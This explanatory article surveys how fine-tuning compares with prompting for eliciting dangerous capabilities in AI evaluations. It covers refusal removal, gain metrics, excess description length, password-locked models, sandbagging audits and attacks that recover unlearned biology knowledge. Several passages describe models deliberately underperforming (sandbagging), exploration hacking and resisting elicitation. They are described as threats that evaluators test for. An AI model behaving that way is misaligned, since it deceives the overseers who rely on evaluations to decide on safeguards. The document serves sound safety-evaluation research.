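# How much fine-tuning adds to prompting in dangerous capability evaluations

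## What the comparison measures

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm or help a person cause it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual subjects as cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy. Developers run these tests before releasing a model. Some also bring in external evaluators, which are independent organisations that test the model or review the developer's tests. The results matter most when a developer has set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which it has said it will add safeguards or restrict release.

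Evaluators cannot let a model attempt a real attack, so they test it on stand-in tasks. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes four typical steps. Evaluators choose a measure of the risk, build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, get the model to do that task as well as it can, and estimate from the score how much harm the model could do outside the test. Researchers call the third step capability elicitation. When elicitation fails, evaluators cannot tell from the score, because a model that underperforms looks just like one that lacks the skill. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call it a false negative when evaluators miss a dangerous capability that the model has.

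A model may score low simply because it refused to answer, lacked a tool that any real attacker would have, or ran out of budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the effect of budget alone. It counts the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model tested could complete it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. About 8 per cent of AISI's narrower cyber tasks required budgets of at least 10 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped earlier would have recorded them as failures.

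### What each method changes

A language model's weights are the very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. Developers set the weights in a long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, then adjust them in later stages that take less compute. Evaluators of the finished model can leave the weights unchanged and vary the prompt, or they can change the weights by fine-tuning.

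Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The evaluator changes only the input text, by giving clearer instructions, asking the model to break the problem into parts, or including worked examples before the real question. Including worked examples is known as few-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the technique famous. GPT-3 typically saw a few dozen solved examples before each unsolved question, and on many benchmarks it scored only slightly below the best fine-tuned models of the time. The model doesn't retain the examples from one question to the next, so the evaluator has to include them each time.

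Scaffolding, which also leaves the model's weights unchanged, is software around the model that supplies tools, repeated steps or several attempts. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives a range of examples: access to a command line or the internet, a program that produces many candidate answers and picks one, a loop in which the model revises its own work, or several copies of the model that criticise one another.

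Fine-tuning is further training that changes a trained model's weights, and it comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies questions with good answers and trains the model to produce similar ones. Someone must first write or collect those answers, and Redwood Research worries that a model that imitates human demonstrations may miss approaches that suit it better than they suit people. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers, because the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training reinforces whatever scored well. It does need a reliable grader, which is easy to build for a capture-the-flag challenge (a cybersecurity exercise in which the solver exploits a flaw to find a hidden string) and much harder to build for a long written plan.

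Either form can raise a score by revealing a skill the model already had or by teaching it a new one, and the score alone does not show which happened.

### Removing refusals is a separate job

Developers train most released models to decline harmful requests, but further training can undo this. The wording "we fine-tuned the model" causes confusion because it can describe two different kinds of training. Refusal removal stops a model declining harmful requests without aiming to improve its skill. It produces a helpful-only model, which has little or no tendency to refuse. Task-specific fine-tuning aims to raise skill in the hazardous domain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) distinguished between the two in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which tested OpenAI's gpt-oss. A near-final version of that model scored 0.0 on one biology test because it refused.

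The distinction matters in practice because a developer can let evaluators query a helpful-only model without letting them fine-tune on their own data. Charnock and colleagues propose a scheme for describing evaluators' access in which such querying counts as black-box access, since the evaluator only sends text and reads the output. Fine-tuning is a level deeper and carries greater security risks. So anyone who argues that evaluators need to fine-tune has to show what they would gain beyond a helpful-only model and good tools.

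The fine-tuning gain is the best score after task-specific fine-tuning minus the best score from prompting and scaffolding a helpful-only version of the same model.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that evaluators give one model a test marked out of 100 and obtain the scores below. All the numbers are invented.

| Version of the model | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Released model, which refuses every question | 0 |
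| Helpful-only version, plain prompt | 40 |
| Helpful-only version with good scaffolding | 46 |
| Fine-tuned version with the same scaffolding | 52 |

Fine-tuning added only 6 of the 52 points between the top and bottom rows, but comparing those two rows alone would credit it with all 52. Removing the refusals added 40 points, all from skill that the released model already had but its refusals had hidden, and scaffolding added the other 6. An evaluator with a helpful-only version and competent engineers would have reached 46 without changing any weights.

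A subtler mistake is to compare the fine-tuned version with the helpful-only version on a plain prompt. That gives a difference of 12 points, but half of it comes from the scaffolding. Training might add more than 6 points to a model without a scaffold, because scaffolding and training can fix the same problem, such as submitting answers without checking them. The definition therefore subtracts the best score available without training.

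Whether a 6-point gain matters depends on where the threshold lies and how long the test is. If the developer has promised extra safeguards at a score of 50, fine-tuning that raises the score from 46 to 52 changes the decision, but it would not if the threshold were 30 or 70. With 100 questions marked right or wrong, and two independent runs, the difference between those scores has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 7 points, so the whole gain could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to a little over 2 points.

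### What a fair comparison needs

The prompted and fine-tuned models must start from the same base model, or differences between the base models will be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning. Both must also be free of refusals, which a helpful-only label does not guarantee. Redwood Research points out that a model trained to be helpful-only might still have some aversion to dangerous tasks. If task-specific training removes that aversion, the score will rise even if the model is no more capable. Evaluators can guard against this by counting refusals from both models.

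Equal tools and equal effort are harder to arrange. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) held models and questions fixed and changed the scaffold, using questions from GAIA, a benchmark of ordinary assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst of three scaffolds. That gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so scaffold design may not explain the whole difference. Still, even 14 points is more than twice the fine-tuning gain in the invented example. A study that gives its trained model a better scaffold than its untrained one could report a gain of that size even if fine-tuning added nothing.

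Both sides should get the same tools, token budget and amount of engineers' time, but each should be free to use whatever setup suits it. The scaffold that did best for Opus on GAIA's easier questions was not the one that did best on the harder ones, and a trained model may likewise work best in a different loop from an untrained one. Engineers' time is the easiest of these resources to forget. A fine-tuning project naturally takes weeks of skilled work, while the prompt it is compared with may take an afternoon. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in one study and did lighter work on the rest.

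The token budget needs the same care. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability across a range of computing budgets and treating the choice of protocol as part of the evaluation's design. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited the capability.

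Fine-tuning needs a training set, and if test questions or close copies of them leak into it, the model can score well from memory. Researchers therefore hold the test questions back until the end. The same rule applies to prompting, because an evaluator who tries fifty prompts on the test questions and reports the best result has fitted the prompt to the test. Evaluators should instead use a separate set of practice questions to choose the prompt, and to choose among saved versions of a fine-tuned model.

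*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning with putting examples in the prompt, while controlling for the model, its size and the number of examples. The two approaches generalised similarly to unfamiliar data, with large variation in both. The models had at most 30 billion weights, and the tests did not cover dangerous capabilities. This design is well suited to the narrow question of what changing the weights does that reading the same examples does not. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could achieve has a broader question. Fine-tuning can use thousands of examples where a prompt may have room for dozens, and that advantage is part of what a right to fine-tune would provide. It seems reasonable to let the fine-tuned model use it, provided that the study reports how many examples each side had.

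### Four units for one gain

The simplest way to state a gain is in percentage points. In the invented example, the gain is 52 minus 46, or 6 points. This figure leaves out the starting level. A rise from 2% to 8% is also 6 points, as is a rise from 93% to 99%, but the first still leaves the model with a low score, while the second removes six of every seven errors.

A relative percentage divides the gain by the starting score, so a gain of 6 from a starting score of 46 is 13 per cent. This hides the absolute size of the gain. A model that goes from 1 correct answer in 100 to 2 has improved by 100 per cent but is still useless. The percentage also depends on the baseline. The fine-tuned version is 30 per cent better than the plain helpful-only model, which scored 40, but its percentage gain over the released model is undefined because that model scored 0.

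Performance gap recovered, or PGR, brings in a stronger model as a yardstick. It is the share of the score difference between a weaker and a stronger model that an intervention closes:

PGR = (m(F) - m(W)) / (m(S) - m(W))

Here m is the score, F the fine-tuned model, W the weaker model before training and S the stronger one. If W is the scaffolded helpful-only version, which scored 46, and a stronger model scored 61, the gap is 15 points. Fine-tuning closed 6 of them, so the PGR is 40 per cent. The PGR would be 20 per cent if the stronger model had scored 76, and 150 per cent if it had scored 50. The PGR alone does not show whether fine-tuning raised the score a lot or the stronger model scored only slightly higher than W.

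PGR comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which researchers trained a strong model on a weak model's imperfect answers and measured how much of the strong model's ability this brought out. Their upper reference point was the same strong model trained on correct answers, so a PGR of 1 meant roughly that the training had brought out everything the model knew, and 0 meant that it did no better than the weak model. In studies of dangerous capabilities, the upper reference point is usually a different model, which the fine-tuned model can outperform. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of about 1.8 on one task.

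The formula also fails when the two reference models score about the same. In one pairing in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the weak model scored 0.894 on a benchmark and the model meant to set the ceiling scored 0.891, which makes the denominator negative and the ratio meaningless. Kaunismaa and colleagues avoid this by dropping any task on which the stronger model does not lead by more than four standard errors. This is sound practice, but the resulting average covers only the tasks where the weaker model was clearly behind. The grading method matters at least as much. One of their fine-tuned models recovered 38.8 per cent of the gap under grading that compared its answers with reference answers, and 61.5 per cent under grading that counted technical keywords.

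Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an earlier attempt at a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They defined the compute-equivalent gain as C'/C, where C is the computing power used to train a model and C' is the computing power a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model's score. Most of the prompting, scaffolding and training techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, but they worked from other teams' published results and often could calculate only a lower bound.

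## When fine-tuning reveals a capability and when it teaches one

Almost any model will do better on almost any test after enough training on the right material. If a model scores poorly on a virology quiz, training it on a billion tokens of virology papers will very likely raise its score. The score may rise even if the same papers were in the model's original training data, because the model has now seen them most recently. A sceptic can fairly object that the gain reflects what is in the papers more than what the model could already do.

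Outside safety testing, some researchers propose training every model on a test's subject before comparing them, so that no model scores higher merely because its developer had already trained it on that kind of question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that when this is done by supervised fine-tuning, the same base model can get substantially different scores depending on which reasoning dataset the tester picks. Even a benchmark's official training set may not match its test questions well. MMLU tests general knowledge, but the training set supplied with it concentrates on reading comprehension.

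The objection that fine-tuning may have taught the capability is weaker if researchers can measure how much the training contributed. Fine-tuning reveals a capability when the model already had most of what the task requires but failed to use it, and teaches one when it supplies what was missing. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the scores before and after training, but they might be able to from the amount of training needed to raise the score.

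### How few parameters are enough

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Elizabeth Donoway and co-authors trained only a tiny number of randomly chosen parameters, or weights, and measured how much this closed the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50 per cent of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent.

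The researchers fitted a logistic curve relating the number of trained parameters to the performance gap recovered. This S-shaped curve starts flat, climbs and then levels off. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, and also when the models had more computing power for answering.

If fine-tuning only a few parameters improves a model's performance, that suggests it revealed a capability rather than taught one, because a few parameters can't hold much information. A parameter stored in 32 bits holds at most 32 bits of information, so 100 of them hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. That is too little for a course in arithmetic, but enough to set the model to answer in a certain form or to use one of its skills rather than another. The parameters were picked at random, so the choice of parameters added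 no information about the task.

This result may not carry over directly to dangerous capability tests. The 50 per cent is a best case, and it came from a model with pretraining only. Such models often do badly simply because they don't answer questions in the expected form. In dangerous capability tests, the fine-tuning gain is measured from a helpful-only model with good prompts and tools, which already has most of the easy improvements. The remaining gain could come from revealing a capability or from teaching one, and the paper offers parameter counts only as a "potential route" to telling the two apart.

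Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reached a compatible answer with a different measure, the length of the shortest computer program that brings a given model up to a chosen score. The program has to contain any examples, extra weights or prompt it uses, so prompting and fine-tuning can be compared on one scale. They tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But models with pretraining only typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes before their performance levelled off, and the developers' later training cut that size by several orders of magnitude. So a pretrained model can hold most of what a task requires and still need a large program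 to adapt it.

Finding a short program shows that the model already held most of the necessary information, but failing to find one doesn't show that the information was missing. No method can compute the shortest program, so a shorter one than researchers have found may still exist. Revealing and teaching are better thought of as two ends of a scale, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a length below which adaptation counts as superficial because they see no principled way to choose one.

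### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to place a training run on that scale. Excess description length, or EDL, is the number of bits needed to encode the training answers while the model learns, minus the number needed to encode them under the final model.

The calculation starts with the number of bits needed to encode a single answer. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and an efficient code uses −log₂(p) bits for an answer with probability p, so better predictions give shorter messages. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one that the model was certain of takes none.

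Suppose Alice has trained a model and wants Bob to have a copy without sending him billions of weights. Both have the starting model, the training procedure and the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the starting model's predictions and sends it. Both then train on it, so their copies stay identical. She encodes the second answer with the slightly improved model, and they repeat this through the rest of the dataset. The total length of her messages is the number of bits used to encode the answers while the model learns.

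Part of that total went on answers that even the finished model would find hard to predict. To remove this part, the researchers test the finished model on new questions, take its average cost per answer, and multiply by the number of training examples:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ through ℓₙ are the model's losses on the n training answers, each measured before the model trains on that answer, and L is the finished model's average loss on new questions. The difference measures the generally useful information the model absorbed.

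An invented example shows how this distinguishes two models that look alike. Both train on eight four-option questions, and the table gives the number of bits needed to encode each answer.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 13 |

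Both models begin by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits on a question with four options. Suppose both finish with an average loss of 0.5 bits on new questions, equivalent to a probability of about 71 per cent on the right answer. Over eight answers, that loss totals 4 bits. The EDL is then 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 bits for model A and 13 − 4 = 9 bits for model B. Model A needed one example to identify the task, whereas model B had to learn how to do it.

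The EDL per example also falls for model A and rises for model B. After four questions, model A has an EDL of 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 bits, or about 0.38 per example, which falls to 0.19 by the eighth question. If model B still needs 1.5 bits per new question after four examples, its EDL is 8 − 6 = 2 bits, or 0.5 per example, which rises to about 1.1 by the eighth.

Donoway and colleagues report the same contrast in tests on several families of small models, with up to 14 billion parameters. When training reveals a skill, EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, and the total is small for the improvement gained. When training teaches a skill, EDL per example may rise at first, and the total is large. The two cases also differ when researchers train adapters, which are small sets of added weights, instead of the whole model. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning once EDL passed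 roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when training revealed a skill, but only above about 1 bit when it taught one.

A single example can have a large effect by showing a model which task is meant. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on how it interprets the task. If it has eight equally likely interpretations and the example fits only one, the example provides 3 bits of information by ruling out the other seven. The model could already add and lacked only the information that the questioner wanted a sum.

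Two controls make the interpretation more believable. When the researchers shuffled the training answers at random, leaving nothing general to learn, EDL dropped to nearly zero. When they first taught a model a component skill such as multiplication, the information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to revealing. *Bits That Count* (2026), the experimental companion paper, also finds the two patterns in reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) provides separate support. Researchers fine-tuned models on the identifiers of terms in a medical vocabulary, and the strongest predictor of how fast a model learned a fact was whether it already held that fact in a form it couldn't reliably produce.

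The measure has several weaknesses that matter for safety testing. It depends on the training procedure, so a badly chosen learning rate can make a revealed skill look like a taught one. The analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning would need further theory. Models also learn the expected answer format early, which can temporarily lower EDL per example even when the skill is new. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that carries the answer.

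When fine-tuning teaches a capability, EDL per example also declines eventually. In their simplified model of a task made up of separate pieces of knowledge, it peaks when the number of examples reaches about 1.8 times the number of pieces, or about 180 examples for a task with 100 pieces. A researcher whose smallest dataset had 1,000 examples would see only the decline and could easily report that the model had the skill before fine-tuning.

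Even when fine-tuning adds little information, the model may not have had the whole skill beforehand. Declèves and Boursier (2026) showed in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* that, for a very simple type of network, pretrained weights holding part of the solution reduce the number of examples needed to find the rest. A language model that knows most of the steps in a procedure may need only a little training to learn the missing one, and that step could turn a useless answer into a dangerous one.

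### Limits on people and limits on models

EDL describes a completed training run, but evaluators mostly want to use a score as an upper limit on what could happen later. In the Redwood Research essay on when elicitation bounds risk, Josh Clymer distinguishes two limits that evaluators tend to conflate.

Evaluators use human-bounding elicitation to estimate how dangerous a human adversary could make a model by prompting, scaffolding or training it. They appoint a red team to play the attacker, and its result is an upper limit on the danger if the team is at least as capable as the attackers it represents. Clymer imagines 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outclass the likely pool of lone terrorists. This is harder to argue for a model with published weights, because no red team can match the whole machine learning research community and its future discoveries. If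 the weights stay on secure servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve.

Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model itself might do in deployment, when real inputs bring out behaviour that the test did not. Clymer's main concern here is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to appear safe. The evaluator trains the model only to stop it from deliberately underperforming. Because no attacker is adding skill in this case, any new skill the training teaches makes the estimate too high.

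Clymer thought models at the time of writing were not capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. Developers have to reassess that judgement for each new generation of models. If it no longer holds, they would fall back on fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned score is an upper limit only if three conditions are met. The training data must resemble the test closely enough that a model which holds back on the test would also hold back in training, the training signal must penalise holding back, and the training must succeed in removing the behaviour.

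Resemblance between the training and test tasks is the hardest of these conditions to arrange. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on the task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, training does not address the sandbagging. The developer could add collusion tasks to the training set, but the model may then learn to collude from them, and the saturation objection applies again. Developers sometimes deliberately keep the two sets different so that training reveals skill without teaching it, but the model can then sandbag on the test tasks alone. An evaluator has to decide whether it would be worse to teach the model a skill or to miss one it is hiding.

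The training signal can fail even with well-matched data. In supervised fine-tuning, human demonstrations may not suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts might well have made them worse. In reinforcement learning, a grader who can't recognise excellent work won't reward it.

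Clymer is fairly optimistic that training can remove sandbagging in ordinary cases. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, and a few examples should be enough to teach it, just as a few examples are enough to remove refusals. In the terms used above, this would be revealing a capability with very little training. Training may work less well if the model sandbags only rarely, because there is little behaviour to correct. Under reinforcement learning, a model might also avoid ever trying the best strategy, so that training never reinforces it, which is known as exploration hacking. A human could counter this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. Clymer regards experiments as better evidence than any of these arguments, and work such as *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* provides some by hiding a skill in a model and then trying to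 recover it.

### The format problem

A model with no tendency to sandbag can still perform well below its best after fine-tuning. Theodore Chapman showed this with chess in *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* (2024), using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Some prompts gave the model the game so far as a single block of standard chess notation, while others gave the same moves as alternating user and assistant messages. Before fine-tuning, about 5 per cent of the model's moves were illegal with the best prompts and a little over 25 per cent with the worst.

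Chapman then fine-tuned the model separately on each format, using the same games. Differences caused by the wording of the instructions largely disappeared, but the gap between the two layouts remained. The models trained on the single block also tended to choose the same moves as one another, but those trained on separate messages did not share this agreement. None of the fine-tuned models played legal moves as reliably as a sister model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which made illegal moves at most about 0.25 per cent of the time with a plain game record and no fine-tuning. An evaluator who had chosen the message format would have underestimated the model's best performance.

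Chapman concluded that a fine-tuned score gives very little information about the best result that many people, working independently, might reach by training the model with different formats. Commenters on the post thought this went too far. They argued that GPT-3.5 had probably seen an enormous amount of chess in the standard notation, so the effect might be specific to chess. OpenAI's fine-tuning service might also have trained only a small adapter, and more data or full training might have closed the gap. One commenter suggested a narrower title, "When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities", which Chapman used in a follow-up.

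That follow-up, *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation* (2024), tested a different model, GPT-4o-mini, on labelling 256 tweets as positive or negative. Chapman trained versions with four pairs of labels, some natural ("Positive" and "Negative") and some arbitrary ("Horizontal" and "Vertical"). All four versions could also do the task in French, but only the two trained on natural labels ever gave the opposite answer when instructed to. Chapman had hoped to use the effect to overturn a past safety evaluation but reported failing to do so. So the format problem is real, but this work does not show that it hid a dangerous capability.

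The result of fine-tuning also depends on chance. *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning* (2026) repeated fine-tuning runs on speech models, changing only the random seed, and found that one run could bring out a model's full ability while another fell short. Speech classification is very different from bioweapons or hacking, but evaluators can easily apply the lesson by treating the score from one fine-tuning run as a minimum for what the model can do. Treating it as a ceiling requires several runs with different seeds and a search over formats and training data.

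### Why the threat decides which gains count

If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, an adversary can train the model. A taught skill is then as useful to the adversary as a revealed one, so a human-bounding test should count both. But revealing a skill may take one good example, while teaching one takes a dataset that the adversary must find, write or collect from a stronger model, as in the chemistry experiments of Kaunismaa and colleagues. A fair test gives the red team whatever data and computing power a plausible adversary could get.

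The saturation objection is much weaker here, because if training on public virology papers would make a model dangerous, it hardly matters whether the danger came from the papers or the model. A narrower version of the objection still applies, since training can improve the score on a proxy task without improving the skill the task is meant to measure. For example, a model trained on virology questions may get better at answering them without becoming more helpful in a laboratory. Evaluators can check for this by testing the trained model on a different kind of task from the one they trained it on.

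When outsiders can reach a model only through the developer's service, the relevance of fine-tuning results depends on whether that service offers fine-tuning. If it does, customers can teach the model new skills, subject to any checks the developer places on training data, and the test should include those checks. If it doesn't, customers are limited to prompts and scaffolds, and a gain from fine-tuning matters mainly as a warning that the model already has a skill which a better prompt might also bring out. A low EDL strengthens that warning. A skill that took thousands of examples to teach is of little use to these customers unless the weights leak.

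The same distinction matters for sandbagging, since a model can only hide a skill it already has. In the earlier invented example, the full 6-point gain from fine-tuning would count when a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights. For a closed model with no fine-tuning service and well-protected weights, only the part of the gain that came from revealing an existing skill would count.

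## Experiments on models with hidden or removed capabilities

Researchers can't tell from a low score whether a skill is missing or hidden, so they sometimes hide or remove a skill themselves. They then try to recover it and compare the result with the model's original performance.

### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between having a capability and showing it. Under the paper's definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A reasonable prompt can't supply the skill itself, so it could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. The capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know a prompt that works.

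Experimenters created hidden capabilities by training a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the experimenters try to reach that score by fine-tuning without the password. A performance gap recovered of 100 per cent means they have reached it, and the measure is clear because both reference scores, with and without the password, come from the same model. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses a password-locked model as a reference case because the password restores the original performance almost perfectly.

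The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In most of these experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters produced the weak answers. A fifth task, applying simple functions to short strings of numbers, used far smaller models.

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions in MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a long answer contains more information and is harder to memorise. A choice among four letters contains only about 2 bits, and a weak model sometimes picks the right letter too, so one correct letter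 hardly shows the model which of its two behaviours the trainer wants.

On code critiques, fine-tuning the locked model on reference critiques never brought it up to the level of the password-unlocked model, however many critiques it saw. This is probably because the experimenters had trained the strong model further on its own critiques, using a form of reinforcement learning, which made it better than supervised fine-tuning on the reference critiques could. When they fine-tuned the locked model on the strong model's critiques, it came very close to full performance, so the lock was not the obstacle. The locked model couldn't imitate the reference critiques well, and an evaluator in practice would have nothing better to train it on.

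Poor demonstrations also limited recovery. Models trained on answers from the weaker Llama 7B outperformed it but often stayed well below their own hidden ability, and more demonstrations did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of real evaluations that relied on such data. For example, in its 2024 testing of Claude 3, Anthropic elicited chemical, biological and cyber capabilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

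Training on good demonstrations from one category of maths problems restored performance on the others, and this often worked even when each category had its own password. But training on a subject that the lock had never covered was not very effective.

Reinforcement learning often worked when the experimenters had no good demonstrations but could tell right answers from wrong ones. In one version, they ran 50 rounds, each time training the model on the best 64 of its 640 attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and critiques if the locked model was not too bad to begin with. On maths, the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem, so there was little good behaviour to reinforce. A locked model that produced random text did not improve at all.

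The results may overstate how well fine-tuning works, for two reasons. First, the experimenters had trained the weak models to imitate the strong ones, which left traces of good behaviour for reinforcement learning to build on. Second, a lock added to a finished model may be superficial and so easy to remove. To check this, they trained small models from scratch with the lock in place. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small.

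The study can't say how prompting compares with training, because its designers made no effort to build locks that resist prompts.

### The same test on larger models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did compare prompting with fine-tuning, using models ten times as large. One team at AISI and its partners prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that underperformed unless a trigger was present, and the other three were benign. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models without training them, and then 80 more in which it could train them.

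Prompting misled the second team because Cedar, a model that underperformed on nearly everything, improved less than some of the benign models when the team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of each task then raised Cedar's score above what it had reached with its password.

Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges, where prompting raised its score by 8 percentage points. The team ran out of time to fine-tune it on these challenges, but in a later test, training on one demonstration raised its score by about 35 points. That is nearly three times the 13 points that entering Oak's password restored.

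Unlocking hidden skills cannot account for all of that gain. Benign models improved too, in one case by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100 per cent because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The team also tested the model after each pass through the demonstration and kept the version that gained most on the evaluation itself, which inflates every figure. These problems matter mainly for estimating how much skill was hidden, rather than for making sure that none stays hidden.

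Removing refusals did not help with either locked model, and scores on most tasks fell in the process. Earlier studies had unlocked models this way, but often with training data much closer to the test. So a helpful-only model can still have hidden skills, and an evaluator can't assume that removing refusals removes every other cause of a low score. Training on a different task worked for Cedar but did almost nothing for Oak, whose weakness was confined to one kind of test. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for other reasons, and that a model might resist elicitation training.

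Someone with access to a model's internals can also elicit hidden capabilities without changing the weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The method did as well as fine-tuning and needed only about 40 pairs of recordings, one of the model performing honestly and one of it underperforming. For the password-locked models, though, the honest recordings came from runs with the password, which an outside evaluator would not have.

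### Knowledge removed after training

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model and leave the rest intact. It is a harder test than password-locking because it is intended to destroy the knowledge.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights. The table gives the scores and the gap recovered, which is calculated from them. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

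| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | – |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 4% | 93% |
| Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 18% | 70% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 18% | 84% |
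| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 2% | 88% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 30% | 102% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 5% | 91% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 2% | 19% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 3% | 85% |

An evaluator who could only use prompts would have concluded that most of these methods had worked. Tampering recovered at least 70 per cent of the gap for every method except Tamper Attack Resistance, which had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently.

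Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering, even though every run used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step is far too little to teach a model a subject, even though the training texts were biology papers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

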